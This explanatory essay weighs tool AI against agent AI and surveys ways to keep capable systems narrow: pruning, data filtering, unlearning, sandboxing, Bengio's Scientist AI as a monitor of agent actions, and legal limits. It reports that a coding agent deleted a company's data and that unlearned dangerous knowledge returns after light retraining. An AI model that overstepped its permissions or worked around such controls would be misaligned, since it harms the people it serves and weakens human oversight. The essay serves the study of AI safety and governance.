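A tool AI only produces answers, and people decide what to do with them. An agent AI acts on its own. Holden Karnofsky, who proposed that advanced AI should normally be a tool, gave the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driver free to ignore it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argues that such an arrangement would not last, for two reasons.

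The first argument is economic. If a decision takes ten seconds, five for the program and five for the person checking it, removing the person only doubles the speed. If the program then becomes a hundred times faster, the decision takes 5.05 seconds with the person and 0.05 without, so removing the person makes it about a hundred times faster. As programs get faster, waiting for people slows decisions by a larger factor, and competitors that don't wait have a growing advantage.

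People can also make the decisions worse. In "advanced chess", human players compete with the help of chess programs. Gwern describes how grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used a program to check for blunders. Later, players mainly chose among moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mostly by preparing the opening.

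The second reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can limit itself to giving answers, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can also choose which data to learn from, how long to think and what to try next. Gwern cites AlphaGo, which first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

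Later programs support this. AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing itself, beat a similar network trained on human games, and Dreamer 4 got further in Minecraft when it practised than when it only copied people.

Gwern argues that a system trained on human examples will have large gaps in its understanding, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and so never show their consequences. He expects competition or reinforcement learning to expose such gaps quickly. KataGo, a Go program, is a harder case for this argument. It learned by reinforcement learning, but researchers found its trouble with ring-shaped groups only when they trained an opponent to look for weaknesses.

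Another reply is that learning to predict a fixed collection of data is the most efficient way to turn computation into intelligence, so most of an agent's ability will come from a large predictive model inside it. The five-game comparison is consistent with this, since GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which learned mostly from existing text and images, beat every agent trained on human play. Gwern considers such training a form of learning to act, because much of the text records what people did and planned. The disagreement is therefore partly about definitions.

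Even if the whole argument is right, it does not show that narrow systems become general. Each trained version of AlphaZero is an agent that plays only one game, while a chatbot that only answers questions is a tool that covers a huge range of subjects. Stockfish is limited to chess whether it suggests moves to someone reviewing a game or plays the moves itself in a tournament.

The argument applies better to models that are already broad. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 when it could write and run programs in an ordinary coding harness than when it played directly, with no change to its weights. There is also a commercial reason to make such changes. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* says companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. Gwern allows that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but expects the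 pressure to remain.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thought AI might come to do every useful task without anyone building a single general agent. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, calls this "comprehensive AI services". His main argument goes as follows:

1. What people want from AI is services, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem.
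2. No single service needs every ability.
3. Developing a new service is also a task, and AI can do more and more of it.
4. A growing collection of services, including the service of developing new ones, could therefore do everything that people would want from a general agent. There is little practical reason to build the agent.

A service can have a narrow task and still need broad knowledge. Drexler's example is machine translation. A system translates better if it understands sports, chemistry and human motives, but its task is still only to turn one text into another. Drexler also thought that people would probably build general agents unless someone actively prevented it, and that advanced services would make them easier to build.

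Drexler asks why anyone would train one system on a comprehensive range of tasks. In 2019, networks had difficulty transferring skill even between similar games, so he saw little reason to expect an advantage from learning conversation, driving and AI research together. Evidence from the time supported his view, since DQN often failed when only a game's mode changed. In 2022, none of Gato's earlier training helped it learn Atari Boxing.

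Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas language models showed that one general technology could provide many of them. He thought this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his claim that a single general agent would be needlessly complicated. He also observed that a general model is easy to adapt to a particular job, so general models can help produce specialised systems.

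Drexler's third premise has held up much better. Twin and the system that Lehrach and colleagues built both create a narrow player on demand by having a language model write a program for one game. This is close to Drexler's service for developing new services, but in both systems the language model that writes the program is general-purpose. The history therefore supports his picture of many task-specific systems more than his suggestion that people could do without a general one.

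People still disagree about how well Drexler's forecast has held up. Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026) credits him with seeing, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first arrive as a set of interacting services rather than as one independent agent. Drexler has kept to this view. His *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes intelligence as a resource that people can direct through structured workflows.

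Drexler also points out that if a thousand copies of a system share the same training, the training cost per copy is only a thousandth of the total. This favours a specialist such as Stockfish, which many people use, but a general model can spread its training cost over different tasks as well as different users. Suppose training a specialist for some game costs $1 million and running it costs almost nothing, while an existing general model can play the game for $340, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC tests. The specialist becomes cheaper only after about 3,000 games, so nobody would build one for a game that people will play ten times.

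### The routes in the history of game programs

| Route | Examples | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Gemini Flash-Lite trained to play video games; GPT-5.6 Sol given a coding harness | Gwern, when people give a tool the power to act |
| Reuse | AlphaGo's method developed into AlphaZero, MuZero and AlphaTensor | Yudkowsky and Sutton |
| Replacement | General models overtaking AlphaProof in mathematics | Gwern, when agents drive out tools; Drexler argues that general agents have no compelling advantage |

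Adding abilities to a system has worked mainly when the system was already broad. Deep Blue and AlphaZero's chess player could not represent the moves of draughts or Go, and none of the strongest single-game programs in this history became broad through additions to the program itself. Gemini Flash-Lite, by contrast, already had a wide range of abilities before DeepMind trained it to play, and it lost some of them during that training.

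General systems began replacing specialised ones late, and have done so unevenly. General models soon took over in competition mathematics, but they have not displaced Stockfish. The contest is closer in video games, where the general models that beat the agents trained on human play still lost to the much smaller Script2Play. There is still room for specialised systems because each game has its own structure. Luo and colleagues conclude from their survey that broad pretraining gives a model more ways to connect to games but does not remove that structure.

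Reusing methods is by far the most common route from specialised systems to later ones, and it occurs throughout this history. Alpha-beta search served chess, draughts and Othello. AlphaGo's combination of search and learning spread to other board games, Atari, video compression and mathematics. For years this reuse produced one narrow system after another. Broad systems came when researchers combined methods that had worked in games, such as reinforcement learning, with networks trained on a wide range of human data. Specialised systems also supplied examples for training broad ones, as they did for Gato, but remained narrow themselves.

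Checking a finished system would therefore detect an attempt to extend it but miss the other two routes. If DeepMind had locked AlphaZero's weights in 2017, the chess-playing version would still play only chess, but the company could have built MuZero anyway.

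## Ways to keep a capable system narrow

AlphaZero's chess player stayed narrow because it trained only on chess. A developer who wants a specialised system can still train one that way, or start with a broad model and cut it down. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested both approaches and found problems with each.

### A narrow skill that needs broader training

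Their main experiment used a puzzle about parity, which means whether a number is odd or even. A small version has two switches and six digits, each of which is 0 or 1. If switch A is on, the network has to say whether the first three digits contain an odd or even number of 1s. Switch B asks the same about the last three digits. If both are on, all six digits count. With the digits 101100, the answers are:

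| Switches on | Digits that count | Number of 1s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101 | 2 | Even |
| B | 100 | 1 | Odd |
| A and B | 101100 | 3 | Odd |

A network that can already do the first two subtasks only has to combine their answers to do the third, since an even number plus an odd number is odd. But it has to work out from examples which digits belong to which switch.

The real version had four switches and 64 digits. Each switch controlled four digits, so the composite task, with all the switches on, depended on 16 digits. When the training data included the four simpler subtasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within two billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. When the data contained only the composite task, none of the 40 learned it.

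Parity is hard to learn because a nearly correct method does no better than guessing. For example, the results of a network that uses 15 of the right 16 digits give no sign that it is close. There are 635,376 ways to choose four digits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer of a successful network solves the four subtasks and the second combines the answers. Networks with two hidden layers learned faster than networks with one, which fits this idea. But 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer also learned the composite task, so a division of work between layers can't be the whole explanation.

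The researchers call the task "fairly contrived" and do not know how often real skills depend on each other so strongly. They point out that a self-driving car does not need to train on a broad collection of text. A chess program does not need broad training either, perhaps because positions close to checkmate serve as the easier lessons.

Training only on narrow data should work best when the field itself includes easier problems that lead up to the hard ones. Stockfish's network learned only from chess positions, whereas AlphaProof's began as a language model trained on code and mathematics.

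### Cutting down a broad network

If a skill does need broad training, a developer could train a broad network and then remove everything except that skill. The simplest way is pruning, which means deleting some of the network's neurons, the small units that each combine several inputs into one number. Michaud and colleagues switched off each neuron in turn, measured how much the error on the wanted task changed, and deleted the neurons whose removal changed it least. They then trained the remaining network briefly to repair the damage.

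The researchers tried this on networks that had learned two separate families of parity tasks, aiming to keep one family and remove the other. In many networks, some of the same neurons served both. Even after the researchers had pruned as much as they could without losing the wanted tasks, a little training often brought back part of the unwanted family. Results varied a good deal between networks, and in some, pruning removed the unwanted tasks completely.

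A sparsity penalty worked better. Before pruning, the researchers trained the network further on the wanted task and added this amount to its error:

penalty = λ × Σ √( sum of the squares of one neuron's weights )

The sum runs over all the neurons, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Before multiplying by λ, a neuron with weights of 3 and 4 adds √(9 + 16) = 5, and one with weights of 0.03 and 0.04 adds 0.05. Reducing the smaller weights to zero removes that 0.05, whereas it would remove only 0.0025 under an ordinary penalty on squared weights. The sparsity penalty therefore tends to eliminate whole neurons that the wanted task does not need. After 10,000 steps of this training, the researchers could prune more neurons, and they could not recover the unwanted task at any level of pruning.

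They also compared pruning with distillation, in which a new, smaller network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. In one test, the narrow task was to recognise handwritten even digits, and the original network recognised all ten digits. Pruning produced smaller networks from less data than distillation or training from scratch. Only pruning reliably reached 97% accuracy with fewer than 25 neurons.

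The last test used Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, and the narrow task was predicting the next token in Python programs. As before, pruning the model and then retraining it on Python needed much less data than the alternatives. But deleting neurons at random worked about as well as choosing them carefully, once the network had enough retraining. This suggests that the model has no separate group of neurons for Python.

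This test shows how to make a small model that is good at Python, but it doesn't show that the model is narrow. A model that has lost half its neurons may still answer questions about history. Michaud and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not measure what else the pruned models could do.

It is also unclear whether this approach can work in general. If a broad model consists of many separate mechanisms for different kinds of task, a developer should be able to extract the useful ones. If its ability comes from a single method of thinking, a narrow system as strong as the general one may be much harder to build. The entanglement in the networks does not show which is true, because separate mechanisms can share neurons.

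### Filtering the training data

Most specialised language models today are general models fine-tuned for a particular job. Fine-tuning adds skill at that job but usually leaves much of the model's other ability intact. SIMA 2, for example, could still do much more than play games after it was trained on video games.

A developer can instead leave a subject out of a broad model's training data. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text that could help someone make biological weapons from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion weights, then tried to teach the finished models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of such text, which made them more than ten times as resistant as models protected by methods applied after training. The filtering did not weaken the models' unrelated abilities.

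However, the filtered models could still use the dangerous information when it appeared in their input, for instance through a search tool. This weakness may matter more as models get better at learning during use. A model that can learn the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, as GPT-6 Astra did, could perhaps also learn from a textbook on a subject left out of its training.

Filtering is also difficult to do well. The training data covers much of the internet in many languages, so a filter will miss some harmful text and discard some useful text. Testing a different filter requires another expensive training run. The resulting model has a gap in its knowledge but is still far broader than a system that can only play chess. To make a language model narrow with filtering, a developer would have to remove nearly everything, and the parity experiment suggests that some of the wanted skills would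 suffer.

### Whether removed skills come back

Unlearning is an attempt to remove a skill from a trained model. Typically, a developer trains the model to give useless answers on one subject while keeping its other answers the same. This costs far less than training a new model, but the skill usually comes back after a little further training.

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger showed in 2024 that knowledge often remains in a model after unlearning. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, then retrained the model on some of those facts and tested it on the others. The facts could not be guessed from one another, so the retraining could not have taught the model the test answers. The model still recovered 88% of its original accuracy. In the same year, Jakub Łucki and colleagues used only ten unrelated training examples to restore most of the dangerous knowledge that a well-known unlearning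 method had suppressed.

Researchers have since designed methods specifically to withstand retraining. In independent tests, even the best of these lasted only several hundred steps, compared with 10,000 for O'Brien's filtered models.

A developer can teach almost any skill to a large enough network, so removal has succeeded if teaching the skill again takes about as much data and computation as teaching it to a similar network that never had it. The sparsity penalty appears to have come close to meeting this standard in the parity networks, but those had at most a few hundred neurons and handled only a few tasks.

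Distillation may help with larger models. In 2025 Bruce Lee and colleagues applied unlearning to a model, then trained a partly or fully randomised copy to imitate its outputs. The copy learned the wanted skills from those outputs, but it picked up much less of the hidden knowledge, which did not show up in them. At the method's strongest setting, the copy resisted retraining about as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60–80% of the computation needed to train again from scratch. Those figures come from small experiments with languages and arithmetic.

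### Restricting actions and tools

The remaining option is to limit what the model can do without changing its weights. A developer can run it in a closed environment (a sandbox) where its actions can't affect anything outside, or give it only the tools for one job. AlphaZero had this kind of limit by design, since it could output only moves.

Restrictions can make a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 without programming tools. But anyone with access to the model can reverse such a restriction within minutes by connecting the missing tools. A company that runs a model on its own computers can at least control who does this, but it loses that control if it publishes the weights. The best published models are only months behind the best private ones.

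A restriction must also cover the right actions. In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a software company's data, although its users had wanted help with programming. Permission to change files is enough for an agent to do such damage, but a programming assistant would be much less useful without it. A chess program doesn't involve this trade-off because its moves have no effect outside the game.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

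All these methods cost money or reduce performance, so developers need a reason to use them. Michaud and colleagues give several. A narrow system is cheaper to run, has fewer dangerous abilities, and may be easier to understand and check. It may also be less likely to escape human control, because acting independently in the world takes a wide range of skills.

Researchers from 13 countries, who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety, developed the last argument further. They distinguish autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (the range of tasks) and intelligence (skill at a task). They consider systems with a high degree of all three the hardest to control, and think removing any one of them helps a great deal.

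| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Low | Low | High |
| A robotic lawnmower | High | Low | Low |
| A future self-driving car better than any human driver | High | Low | High |

The group considers the risk of losing control of such a car negligible because the car could only drive. The group recommends research on limiting each property: sandboxes for autonomy, unlearning for generality, and weaker models for simple jobs.

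In this scheme, AlphaZero resembles the car. It chose every move without human help and played better than any person, but it could not plan anything outside the game. SIMA 2 is more general and can act for long periods when Gemini sets its tasks, though it is not especially intelligent compared with the largest models.

The argument is about loss of control, but narrow systems can be dangerous in other ways. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues took a drug-design program that normally avoided toxic molecules and made it look for them instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The program was about as narrow as AlphaFold and posed no risk of escaping human control, but a person could have misused it.

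A narrow system can still be unreliable, as KataGo's losses to amateur Go players show. A self-driving car with a similar blind spot could kill people without escaping human control.

People can also combine limited systems. The Singapore group notes that someone can split a harmful task into steps that each look harmless and send them to different models. Drexler's collection of services would be general as a whole even if each service were narrow, and whatever coordinated them might need much of the breadth that the individual services lacked.

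### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would mainly limit autonomy. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the greatest danger comes from combining superhuman ability with agency, the pursuit of goals by acting on the world. They mention three ways to make an agent less dangerous: restrict its knowledge to one field, restrict its actions, or restrict how far ahead it can plan. AlphaZero had the first two restrictions but not the third, since much of its strength came from planning ahead.

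Scientist AI is a proposed system that would know a great deal but have no goals. A world model would produce theories that might explain the available data, and a second part would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. People could use the system for scientific research or to check an agent's actions. Before each action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit set by people, such as 1%.

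A prediction can also influence events. If many people trust a system's forecast of an election, the forecast may change how they vote. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking what would happen if the system did not exist or had no effect. They also want its training objective not to depend on what happens after it answers, so that it has no incentive to make its predictions come true.

The main objection is that people can easily turn a system that only answers questions into one that acts. A noughts-and-crosses network that only estimates who is winning can't play by itself, but a few lines of code can try each legal move, have the network evaluate the result, and play the move it rates highest. In the same way, someone could ask Scientist AI which action would be most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, and ask again. If Gwern is right that competition rewards systems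 that act, someone would probably try this.

Bengio and colleagues partly anticipate this, since they expect others to build agents and want Scientist AI to supervise those agents. Scientist AI could also refuse to answer questions whose answers would be dangerous. These protections would work only if whoever controlled the system kept them in place. The proposal deals much better with the risk that a system will develop harmful goals of its own than with the risk that people will give it harmful goals.

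### Aguirre's limits

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to discourage AI systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. He proposes capping the computation used for any AI system at 10<sup>27</sup> operations for training and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for running it. He also proposes making developers strictly liable for harm from systems with all three properties, so a victim would not have to prove negligence. Developers of weaker, narrower or more passive systems would face lighter rules. Aguirre hopes this would push companies towards powerful tools and away from general agents.

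A cap on computation is relatively easy to check, because large training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips. But computation is a poor measure of breadth. A company could use an enormous amount of it to train a model that only forecasts weather, while a language model trained with much less could write, program and play games. Better methods also get more from the same computation. DreamerV3 beat MuZero at Atari with far less computation, so a cap that keeps systems limited today may not do so a few years later.

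Liability targets the dangerous combination more directly, but a court would have to decide how much generality is too much. Strict liability is also less useful against the largest disasters, because it depends on someone being left to sue and a company being able to pay.

### General-purpose models in European law

European law already distinguishes between narrow and general models. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market.

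These phrases are vague, so the European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 with a rough test. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model can meet both criteria and still not be general-purpose if its job is narrow, as with a large model that only transcribes speech. The Commission also lists models trained to play chess or video games as examples outside the definition.

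AlphaZero and MuZero would therefore not count as general-purpose models, because the Act applies to each trained network, regardless of how broadly its training method can be applied.

SIMA 2 plays video games, but it is a harder case because it kept much of Gemini's ability to hold a conversation, write code and solve mathematics problems. If Google sold it, SIMA 2 would probably count as a general-purpose model because of these other abilities, even if Google called it a "video game agent". As a research project, it may fall under the exception.

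### The precursor traits in a US bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would go much further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Penalties could reach 20 years in prison. The bill is not law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it is unlikely to pass Congress.

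*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill they sponsor, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system needs to meet only one. The first covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

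The bill would also ban any system with any of six "precursor" traits, which it describes as potentially leading to superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) adds hacking into computers and the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

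Applied to the three game-playing systems, the European and American definitions give these results:

| System | General-purpose under the EU Act | Superintelligence under the US bill | Precursor traits under the US bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | No | No | Probably none |
| MuZero | No | No | Probably none |
| SIMA 2 | Probably, if sold | No | Possibly, because of its language model |

AlphaZero was superhuman at chess, but one game is not a broad range of tasks. The only trait that might apply is "modifying its own functions." If that included learning from its own games, the ban would cover much ordinary reinforcement learning. The phrase more naturally describes a system that decides to rewrite itself, which neither program could do.

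SIMA 2 can write convincing text, so it may be able to deceive someone, although its job doesn't involve deception. It also improved by practising tasks that another Gemini model set and scored. This is closer to a system modifying itself, but people still designed and ran the training.

The traits do not depend on generality, so they could also apply to narrow systems. Urbina's drug-design program could help design chemical weapons, and the sponsors would probably want to cover it because the danger does not depend on the program's range. Playing poker well involves deceiving people by bluffing, so a list of traits can also cover a poker program that nobody fears. AlphaTensor's faster matrix multiplication helps neural networks run, though it would hardly count as greatly accelerating AI research.

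Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. It points out that the sponsors themselves said today's models can hack into computers and automate AI research, two of the listed traits. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he has suggested a narrower bill against AI that builds better AI. The objection is strong if lawmakers want to stop only future systems, but weaker for those who think today's best models are already too dangerous.

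The phrase about systems that someone could easily modify also matters to a developer who tries to narrow a broad model. Suppose a company suppressed most of a superhuman model's skills and sold it as a chess tutor. If a few hundred steps of training would restore those skills, the model could still count as superintelligent under the bill. To show otherwise, the company would have to measure how hard the skills were to restore, rather than only test what the tutor could do when sold.
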